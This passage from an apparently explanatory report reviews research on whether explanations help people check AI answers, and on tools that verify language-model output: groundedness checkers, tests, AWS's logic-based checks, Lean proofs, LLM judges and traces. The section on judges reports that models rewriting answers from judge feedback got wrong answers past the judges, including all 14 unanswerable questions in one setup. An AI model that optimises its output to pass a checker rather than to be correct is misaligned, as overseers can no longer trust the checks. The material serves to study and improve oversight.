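They make a similar comparison with highlighted text. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, an AI answers "Ulm, Germany" and highlights a sentence in a biography that says so. A reader who trusts the biography can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. In the other case, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights words that influenced the label. The review praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible, so the label is wrong. The highlighted words may be exactly what led the model to its answer, but the reviewer's overall opinion depends on the entire text. To find the mistake, a reader has to go through the whole review and classify it themselves.

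An explanation can also help by exposing an absurd reason, for example if a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to help only rarely, because wrong answers often come with plausible reasons. Even when the reason is absurd, the answer may be right. The patient in this example may still have cancer, so the doctor has to read the scan from scratch.

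They expect even less for decisions such as loans, whose outcomes depend partly on events that nobody can foresee.

### A poor adviser that is easy to check

According to the theory, an AI can be much less accurate than the people it advises and still help them. In Fok and Weld's example, people sort images into 1,000 classes. Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. The AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise work alone:

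Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55

Avery and Blake both now do better than they would alone, and far better than the AI. Blake gains more than Avery (five points versus two) because Blake makes more mistakes for the AI to correct.

The calculation assumes that Avery and Blake are as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as on the others. If the AI recognizes only easy images that Avery would have got right anyway, Avery's accuracy stays at 80 per cent. The example also leaves out the time spent checking. Avery would check 1,000 suggestions and reject 900 of them to gain 20 correct answers, which is worth doing only if each check takes almost no time.

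### Twenty-nine results

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they record whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and the AI achieved complementary performance.

| Complementary performance | Results | Marked as allowing verification |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | 0 |
| Unclear | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three unclear cases, people who saw explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence level did too, so the explanations may have added nothing.

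The match is perfect, but the people who judged the explanations already knew the results. Picking the five successes out of 29 results by luck is very unlikely, since there are 118,755 possible choices. However, Fok and Weld give no procedure for deciding whether an explanation allows verification, and someone who knows that an explanation helped will find it easier to believe that it does.

Deciding whether written reasons allow verification leaves a lot of room for judgement. Seven of the 29 results involve written reasons, and Fok and Weld marked four as allowing verification and three as not. Two of the seven come from studies with multiple-choice questions about long texts, but only one of these was marked as allowing verification. In that study, people could interact with the AI. This may well have made checking possible, but the theory predicts the result only if someone could have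 said so beforehand. The evidence is therefore partly circular, and coding by people who hadn't seen the results would be a fairer test.

In the table, the type of explanation also varies with the type of task. Of the 21 failures, 17 used explanations that show how much each feature contributed to the output, often in tasks that involved predicting something uncertain, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. All five successes involved mazes or questions with definite answers, so the definite answers may have mattered more than the explanations.

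### The maze experiments

An experiment can separate the two by keeping the task the same and changing only how easy the explanation is to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) did this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find the true exit of a maze among four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw a highlighted path. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

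In the first experiment, highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to effort, because a person can find the exit of a small maze about as easily as they can check a path, while in a large maze checking the path takes much less work.

The second experiment is the best evidence that ease of checking matters. Some participants got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of a highlighted line. The information was the same, but they had to trace the path through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and in an exploratory analysis they did no better than people who got no explanation.

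The third experiment made errors hard to miss by changing the colour of the path after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw these paths accepted a wrong answer. In the fourth, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, so some people who could have checked an answer had not thought it worth the effort. The last experiment let people trade pay for help, and they gave up more pay for highlighted paths than for written ones.

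These results support the theory, but the mazes were unusually favourable to it. The path shown crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong and never when it was right, so anyone who spotted a bad path could safely reject the answer. With real maze explanations, a bad path doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations, and that the highlights people usually get from image and text models give only incomplete information about what the model did.

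Fok and Weld count the study as a case of complementary performance. In an exploratory analysis of the large mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people who saw the AI's answer with a path were more accurate than people who saw the answer without one. Showing complementary performance requires comparing the first group with people working alone and with the AI alone, which was 80 per cent accurate.

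### Explanations and sources from language models

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce over-reliance: getting people to weigh the evidence themselves, and helping them understand the AI system and how reliable it is. Fok and Weld's theory favours the first. Language models can be used to test this theory because they can give reasons for an answer, links to sources, or both.

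Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers. A fictitious model called Theta answered them. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to three real web pages, some with both and some with neither. The table shows the percentage of questions participants got right. The last column is the average of the other two because Theta was right half the time.

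| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 |
| Both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept its right answers and less likely to accept its wrong ones, as the theory predicts for something people can check. The benefit was small, however, as people with sources got 52.6 per cent of answers right and could have got 50 per cent by copying Theta or tossing a coin. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

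One reason for the small benefit is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got 37.0 per cent of the questions right, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that gap may exist because careful people open more links. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, perhaps because the links reassured people who never read them.

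Some explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but also contained population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 per cent when it contained a contradiction like this. The drop fits the theory, but participants still usually accepted answers that they could have refuted with simple division.

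*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared explanations with source text as aids to checking AI output. In it, 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 per cent of the facts were false. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs picked by a search program, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

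The study reports how often each group accepted an answer and how often its judgements were correct. Together with the share of false facts, these averages give the number of mistakes of each kind per 100 answers:

| What people could see | Seconds per answer | False facts accepted (of 30) | True facts rejected (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 8 | 6 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 6 | 11 |
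| Explanation | 25.4 | 18 | 1 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 80.8 to 85.7 per cent and did not differ significantly between the groups. But people with explanations accepted more than half of the false facts, while people with paragraphs caught most of them and also rejected more true ones. Paragraphs are therefore a better choice if missing an error is worse than rechecking a correct answer. They suit short answers best. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were the most accurate, though not significantly more so than people with paragraphs.

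The test's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. Participants in this group also couldn't open the article. The results show the danger of an AI that argues for whatever answer it is given, and an AI free to disagree might do less harm.

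### An experiment with real errors

The CSIRO study used false facts made up for the experiment, while *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used errors a language model had actually made. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, collected 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, and had people and an AI fact-checker judge whether each was accurate. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent.

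People and the AI first achieved complementary performance without any explanations. The AI had low confidence in its verdict on 280 of the sentences. It was right on 60.5 per cent of those, while a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3 per cent. Giving just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of assistance to help people with the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. It showed search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people did better with this evidence than without it, and when it was wrong, they did no worse. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people even more when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. Showing two opposing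 arguments side by side had neither effect.

With majority votes from people who had seen the evidence, accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3 per cent. This strongly supports the theory, but practice may account for part of the improvement. The 89.3 per cent came from the first round, while the round that produced the 91.3 per cent allowed people from earlier rounds to take part again. In a later round, unaided people had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and giving them the difficult sentences brought accuracy on the whole set to 90.3 per cent. By then the quotations made no significant difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

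Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who had no means of checking the answers. Most kinds of explanation, including the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, made them more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. But one format, "dual explanation", helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Either this format gave them some way to check the answers, or an explanation can help people who have no way to check.

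People can also benefit from AI answers that come without an explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and did not change significantly on those it got wrong. Some people can apparently recognize a right answer without an explanation, so a test of whether explanations help has to compare answers with explanations to answers alone.

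### Whether the explanation has to be faithful

Fok and Weld claim that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the person check the answer. Suppose the leave assistant produced "sixteen weeks, ten of them on full pay" from memory and only then searched for a passage to cite. The citation would misrepresent how the assistant got its answer, but an employee who read the passage could still confirm that the answer was right. In contrast, a complete list of the weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful but doesn't help a loan officer check the model's output for a single application.

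The argument works well when the person checks everything that matters, but it is weaker when they check only part of an explanation and trust the rest. An employee might confirm two steps of a ten-step calculation and assume that the assistant took equal care with the others. If the assistant made up the steps after choosing the answer, she can infer little about the other eight from the two she confirmed.

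People also tend to assume that explanations are faithful. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its responses included somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. One reasoned that a citation implies the information came from that source. This assumption does no harm if the person reads the source, but it could give people a reason not to read it.

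Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI is good at, and that explanations may be more useful for debugging and audits than for individual decisions. For example, the heatmaps exposed the horse classifier's fault, but people didn't need them to tell whether a photograph contained a horse.

Audits can require an explanation to be faithful to how the model produced its output, even when every fact in the explanation is easy to check. An auditor who confirms an applicant's late payments still doesn't know whether the model used her neighbourhood.

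## Tools that check a language model's output

An employee who opens the passage behind the leave assistant's answer is checking the output by hand. A company whose assistant gives thousands of answers a day will want software to do some of the checking. Some tools compare the output with source documents, some run it, some test it against formal rules, and some ask another model to judge it. These tools check one output at a time, unlike the proofs about networks described earlier.

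### Source documents

*Groundedness* is the extent to which the documents given to a model support the statements in its answer. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) distinguishes groundedness from truth, because a system that answers from documents is only meant to follow them.

Suppose the leave assistant tells an employee, "You can take sixteen weeks of adoption leave, all of it on full pay, if you give four weeks' notice." A typical checker splits the answer into separate claims, finds the relevant passages and labels each claim. Here the only passage on the subject grants sixteen weeks, ten of them on full pay.

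| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She can take sixteen weeks of adoption leave | Supported | The passage grants sixteen weeks |
| All sixteen weeks are on full pay | Contradicted | The passage grants ten weeks on full pay |
| She must give four weeks' notice | Unsupported | The passage doesn't mention notice |

The result depends on how the checker splits the answer into claims. If the second claim had been only "adoption leave is on full pay", a lenient checker might have found support for it in the same passage.

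According to *GSAR* (2026), a tool called RAGAS has a language model label the claims and then reports the share that are supported, which here is one in three. RAGAS calls this score "faithfulness", although it measures groundedness and not whether an explanation matches the model's process. An answer with two contradicted claims and one with two harmless additions can both score one in three, so a company that cares about the difference needs the labels as well as the score. Another tool, Vectara's HHEM, gives the whole answer a single label, hallucinated or not. (A *hallucination* is a statement that a model has made up.)

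A claim labeled as supported can still be false if the document behind it is out of date, such as an old leave file. A true claim about a notice rule may be labeled unsupported because the search program missed the document containing the rule. The label doesn't show whether the search or the model was at fault. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models. It describes teams that had plenty of test results but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the search or the model had caused the failures.

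The checkers also make mistakes when they are given the right passage. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, first released in November 2025, compares several checkers on 377 right and 186 wrong answers to questions about policy documents. Each tool judged every answer three times. MiniCheck approved 84 per cent of the right answers and 35 per cent of the wrong ones, while RefChecker approved 76 per cent of the right answers and 25 per cent of the wrong ones. Most of the researchers work for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells a competing product. They made most of the wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by leaving out a condition, and acknowledge that language models' own mistakes may look different.

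Missed errors matter even more when software repairs only the answers that a checker flags. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector missed 203 answers in which people had marked a hallucination, so the repair step never reached them.

A cited passage can support an answer that the model produced from memory. To test whether the model used the passage, someone can remove it and ask again. If the model still gives the same answer, it didn't need the passage. If the answer changes, the passage probably mattered. The test can fail when two passages contain the same figure, because removing either one leaves the other. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity* describes a detector based on this idea, which removes chunks of the supplied text and scores each sentence of the answer by how sensitive it is to the removal.

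### Running the code

When the output is a program, a computer can run it. Suppose the bank asks a model to write its debt rule as code, and the model produces a function that accepts an applicant if

debt payments / income ≤ 0.40

Some checks work without running the function. A type checker confirms that the program never passes text where the function needs a number. Static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code, might warn that the division fails for an applicant with no income. These checks rule out certain kinds of mistake for every input, but neither can detect that the limit should have been 0.40 instead of 0.45, because the code doesn't contain that information.

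Tests can check whether the function follows the bank's rule. A tester gives the function some applicants, works out from the rule which ones it should accept, and compares the results. A pass shows that the function behaved correctly for those applicants. Testers can estimate how much their tests miss by planting mistakes in the code. For example, if they change "≤" to "<", the function will be wrong only for applicants with debt payments of exactly 40 per cent, so fifty tests without such an applicant would all still pass. There is no general error rate for code that passes its tests, because the rate depends on who wrote the tests and how thorough they were.

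A test's expected results should come from the requirement, not from the code. If the same model writes the code and the expected results, the same misinterpretation of the rule may appear in both. For example, the model might divide a borrower's monthly debt payments by yearly income in the code and use the same formula to calculate the expected results. Every test would pass, and the bank would lend to people with up to twelve times the debt payments it meant to allow.

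### Rules written in logic

Company policies often resemble programs, with conditions and exceptions, and some products translate them into logic so that a computer can reason about them. AWS sells one called Automated Reasoning checks. As An and colleagues describe it, it works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the policy document into variables, such as the number of weeks on full pay, and rules that connect them.
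2. People at the company can inspect the rules, test them and correct mistakes.
3. When a chatbot gives an answer, three language models each translate it into a premise P and a conclusion C.
4. If the translations agree, a program called a solver compares them with the rules, M.

The result is "valid" if C must be true whenever M and P are true. In the answer about leave, P is that the employee has adopted a child, and one conclusion, C, is that she gets sixteen weeks on full pay. The rules give her ten, so C can't be true and the result is "invalid".

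A third result, "satisfiable", means that the answer could be true or false depending on something it leaves out. In the paper's example, a chatbot says that $35.40 isn't enough for a visitor over 65 to enter a park in the low season. This is true if the visitor pays the usual senior price, which is $35.75 including tax. But visitors can also buy credits that cost 60 cents and are worth a dollar each. Although using credits reduces the discount, a visitor who buys fifteen pays $35.34 altogether and can get in. The solver found this case, while two Claude models asked to judge the chatbot's answer accepted it as correct.

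A "valid" result covers only the parts of an answer that the rules have variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the claim may pass.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The results of An and colleagues' test are more complicated. The table counts all the decisions in the test, 558 on wrong answers and 1,131 on right ones. The judges are language models asked directly whether an answer was correct.

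| Checker | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS product, three translations agree | 10 | 169 | 5.6% |
| AWS product, one translation | 27 | 317 | 7.8% |
| Three judges agree | 30 | 366 | 7.6% |
| One judge | 35 | 400 | 8.0% |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 7.3% |

The AWS product wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions. The researchers report this as 99.4 per cent "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. The term has a stricter meaning for neural network verifiers, where approving even one wrong answer makes a tool unsound. The product's accuracy, the share of its decisions that were correct, was 42.4 per cent because it rejected 85 per cent of the right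 answers.

An and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval can do real harm in banking or health care, while a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person. That is reasonable if the company can afford to have people handle most questions. But a customer who reads an approved answer cares about how likely it is to be wrong. On that measure, shown in the last column of the table, the product is only slightly ahead of a judge that approved almost four times as many right answers, and with only ten wrong approvals, that lead could be due to chance. The figures in that column also depend on how many of the answers being checked are wrong, which was a third in this test. If a chatbot were wrong only one time in twenty, the same error rates would make about 0.6 per cent of the product's approvals wrong.

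Human correction of the rules helps. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, the product without correction approved 11 of 44 right answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved 20 right answers and no wrong ones. However, those people had seen about two-thirds of the test cases. With only 18 wrong answers, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 15 per cent, even if those answers had been a random sample of new cases.

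AWS may have based its advertised figure on another test. Outsiders can't repeat this one exactly because AWS hasn't released its version of the data. Buyers would learn more by testing the product on their own policies, with answers their staff have marked as right or wrong.

### Errors in translation

The solver in such a system works almost perfectly, but the language model's translation from ordinary language is less reliable. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

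Suppose the leave policy applies only to staff with at least a year's service, and the translation drops this condition. An employee with five years' service asks about her leave and gets a correct answer. The solver returns "valid" under both the faulty rules and the right ones. The missing condition doesn't matter until someone with three months' service asks, when the solver approves a wrong answer and supplies a formal proof for it.

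Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, measured this kind of hidden error. They used a solver to check whether a translation could be true while a reference version was false, or the reverse. If neither was possible, the two meant the same thing. Of 950 translations produced by language models, 260 led to the same solver verdict as the reference but meant something different. That share applies to their test set, which excluded translations that didn't run, and isn't the error rate of a product.

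Because of how the check works, its verdict can't reveal these errors. Singh and colleagues also tried translating the logic back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original. This scored an AUC of only 0.58 on a subset of the data (as with the pneumonia models, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Checking whether five translations agreed scored 0.86 on the full set. Agreement is useful evidence, but several models can make the same mistake. In An and colleagues' test, requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10. Some of the remaining ten may have come from faulty rules shared by all three translations.

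Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool to help people review the rules that decide who may use which parts of a cloud system. The tool describes in readable form exactly which requests a set of rules allows. On the hardest part of a review task, people's accuracy rose from 39 per cent without these descriptions to 93 per cent with them. The researchers also found that language models explain rules fluently but imprecisely, so a model's own description is a poor substitute.

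### Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. Someone states a theorem in Lean and then writes a proof, which a small program called the kernel accepts only if every step follows from Lean's axioms and earlier results. Lean also allows "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step, so a complete proof must not contain it.

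In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions by a model named Astra to ten long-standing mathematical problems. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs containing no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version.

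A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. One contained a sign error that undermined a central argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, some to repair proofs. Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found that only one was formally verified.

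Even a complete Lean proof certifies only the theorem as someone stated it in Lean. Suppose an analyst wants to prove that no applicant's debt payments exceed her income, and writes the theorem as

income − payments ≥ 0

If the amounts earned and owed are both natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. The theorem is then true for all values, and Lean accepts a proof of it, even though many people owe more than they earn. The proof is correct, but the statement doesn't mean what the analyst intended. Someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean has to compare the Lean statement with the intended one.

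The proof in a paper can also differ from the Lean version. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the two proofs don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone relying on the paper's argument would still have to check it separately.

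A checked proof does not show that a result is new or important. Scientific American reported that one of Astra's results was less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

Finally, Lean certifies that a proof is correct regardless of who or what wrote it, so a certified proof doesn't show how reliable the model is in general. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the October manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. Estimating how often the model's mathematics is right would require a fair sample of everything it produced, including the failures. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute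 of Technology, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems it couldn't solve. Anyone who needs only one of the checked theorems can still use it without knowing how reliable the model is.

### Judges and verifier models

Most outputs, such as a summary or a letter to a customer, cannot be run like code or checked against a formal rule. Companies can instead ask another language model, a *judge*, to give a verdict, or train a *verifier model*, whose only task is to score outputs. Both are quicker to set up than formal rules, but their verdicts are predictions. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of formal checks, calls a judge's reliability "probabilistic" for this reason. It argues that even strong learned verifiers approve too many wrong answers for uses where the acceptable rate is below 1 per cent.

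How well a judge agrees with people depends on the task. In the Google DeepMind study described earlier, an AI fact-checker gave the right verdict on 87.7 per cent of sentences. In An and colleagues' test, a single judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model) matched the labels, which derive from human answers, in only 54.6 per cent of decisions. Extended reasoning raised this to 67.0 per cent, the same score a judge would get by approving every answer. Both versions were still useful for catching errors, as they rejected more than 90 per cent of the wrong answers. A single accuracy figure can't show this, so a buyer should ask how often a judge approves wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

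Automatic judges may also disagree with one another. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used several to count the hallucinations left after repair. They agreed poorly, and the measured benefit of the repair varied substantially between them.

Adding more judges reduces errors less than it would if the judges made their mistakes independently. In An and colleagues' test, one judge approved 35 of 558 wrong answers (6.3 per cent), and three judges unanimously approved 30. If three judges with that error rate made their mistakes independently, all three would approve the same wrong answer only about once in 4,000 cases. The judges were mostly wrong about the same answers. Language models learn from similar text, so a judge is likely to approve the kinds of errors that other models make. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether several responses to the same question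 are consistent, can also miss an error that a model makes every time. It approved 21 per cent of the wrong answers.

The problem gets worse when a model rewrites its answer until a judge approves it. An and colleagues allowed up to ten rewrites, each based on the judge's feedback. Fourteen of the questions could not be answered from the documents, so the judge should have rejected every answer to them.

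| Checker | Approved before rewriting | Approved after up to ten rewrites | Unanswerable questions approved (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS product | 10.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Three judges | 23.8% | 77.6% | 9 |
| One judge, checking each part of the answer | 38.7% | 100.0% | 14 |

Some of the rewritten answers were surely better than the originals, but each attempt is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass the judge, and the last column shows that this happened often. A company that uses a judge in this way should therefore measure the error rate on the final answers, using human reviewers or a checker that was not used in the rewriting.

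Training a verifier on reliable labels can make it much better at a narrow task. Singh and colleagues trained one to spot faulty translations of text into logic. A solver labeled the translations by comparing each with a reference, so nobody had to label them by hand. To give the verifier harder examples, they also made small changes to correct translations, such as reversing a comparison. The trained verifier, which needed only the original text and the translation, scored 0.961, compared with 0.863 for measuring agreement among five translations.

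Some of the test problems also appeared in the training data under other names, but the score was still 0.955 without them. This is a strong result for a task where a solver can supply the right answers. A verifier that judges whether a summary is fair or a letter is tactful would have to learn from people's judgements, because no solver can label those qualities.

### Combining rules and similarity

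*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that checks a language model's output by combining formal rules with softer comparisons. It helps an expert witness in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices for courts and insurers. The expert's case files are confidential, so everything runs on his own hardware, including a small language model that the researchers trained further on 899 reports from his profession.

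HAIMEDA checks each chapter twice. Before the language model writes anything, a logic program tests whether the input is complete. For example, it may accept either the device's type, category and serial number, or its category, a description of the damage and the parties involved. If neither set is complete, the model generates no text and the expert has to supply the missing facts.

After the model has written the chapter, a second program compares it with the input to find details that the model added or left out. It extracts dates, numbers and identifiers and matches them exactly, apart from differences in format, so 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 count as the same date. The model may have reworded whole statements, so the program compares these by combining five measures of similarity, some based on shared words and others on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place sentences with similar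 meanings close together.

To test the checks, the researchers altered values, inserted plausible false statements and removed information, with 100 test runs for each component.

| What HAIMEDA checked | Made-up content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required input, by logic | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers, by exact matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases, by rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
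| Statements, by similarity | 72% | 65% |

The logic program caught 100 per cent of the omissions its rules covered, but it can't detect that a fact is missing if no rule requires it. The other figures are lower partly because false statements can closely resemble true ones. "Sixteen weeks, all on full pay" and "sixteen weeks, ten on full pay" share most of their words and would probably get similar embeddings, although the difference matters a great deal to an employee. Exact matching also missed 17 per cent of made-up values, and Sigloch and Benzmüller note that the results depend on how many kinds of value the patterns cover.

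These detection rates would be more informative with a false-alarm rate. The tests included correct statements, but the paper doesn't report how many of them the system flagged. A checker that flagged every statement would detect all the made-up ones but wouldn't help the expert.

Sigloch and Benzmüller also didn't run an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time to see how much each contributes. They argue that exact matching alone would miss most false statements in free text, and that similarity alone would lose certainty about dates and identifiers. Both points are plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much better the combination is than either part. They left out a language model that checks its own text, arguing that it would share the errors of the model that wrote it. This concern is fair, given how often the three judges made the same mistakes,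 but self-checking would still have been worth measuring, because a judge might have caught some of the 28 per cent of false statements that the similarity scores missed.

In a small trial, the expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three of similar scope without it. The total time fell by 30 per cent. Writing took half as long, but his final review took twice as long.

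## Tools that show how a language model reached its output

Suppose a checker flags the leave assistant's answer, "sixteen weeks on full pay", because its source passage grants only ten weeks on full pay. The company must find out why the assistant made this mistake before it can prevent a repeat. It can consult a *trace*, a record of the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and intermediate outputs behind a result. It can also read any reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Researchers with access to the weights can also study the calculations inside the model. With each of these methods, the best evidence comes from changing something and running the model again.

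### What a trace records

A tracing tool saves a record, called a *span*, for each step the software takes. The table shows a made-up trace for the adoption leave question.

| Step | What the trace contains | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The query "adoption leave"; three passages with scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62 | 0.2 |
| Tool call | A request for the employee's start date; the result, 3 March 2021 | 0.1 |
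| Model call | The model's name, its instructions, the question, the passages and the answer; 1,450 tokens in, 32 out | 1.8 |

The scores show how well each passage matched the query, and a *token* is a word or part of a word.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, gives these details common names so that different tracing tools can read them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers a single call to a model, including calls in which the model outputs a tool request instead of an answer. The details OpenTelemetry names include the standing instructions, the search query, the retrieved documents with their scores, and each tool call's identifier, input and result.

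OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends the scheme to *agents*, programs in which a model chooses the next steps. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, explains that older tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for running an agent. The new spans distinguish agents running on someone else's servers from those inside the company's own program.

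Vendors have built products around the standard. Arize, for example, says its AX product turns these records into traces that show messages, token counts, and tool inputs and outputs. But OpenTelemetry still labels its conventions for both model calls and agents "Development". OpenObserve, another vendor, considers the main chat fields ready for everyday use but says the agent fields are still changing. OpenTelemetry also tells developers of existing tracing software not to switch to newer conventions by default, so two programs at the same company may record the same step differently.

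Traces may also lack the most useful part, the text of prompts and responses, because recording it is optional, according to OpenObserve. A company may have good reasons not to record it, since questions about leave can mention an employee's health or family. But its engineers will then see that the model received 1,450 tokens and took 1.8 seconds, without seeing the passage it got wrong.

### Finding the faulty step

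An engineer who has the full trace can start with the passages in the model call. If the leave passage says "sixteen weeks on full pay", the assistant repeated it correctly and somebody has to update the file. If the leave passage is missing, the search failed, perhaps because it ranked that passage fourth and the software passes only three to the model. If the passage is there and grants ten weeks on full pay, the error occurred in the model call. The product teams that Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble making this distinction.

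The engineer needs the text the model received that day. In an example from OpenTelemetry, the record of a retrieved document contains only an identifier and a score. If the personnel department has since corrected the file, the identifier may point to the new version, so the company should store the passage itself or the file's version number.

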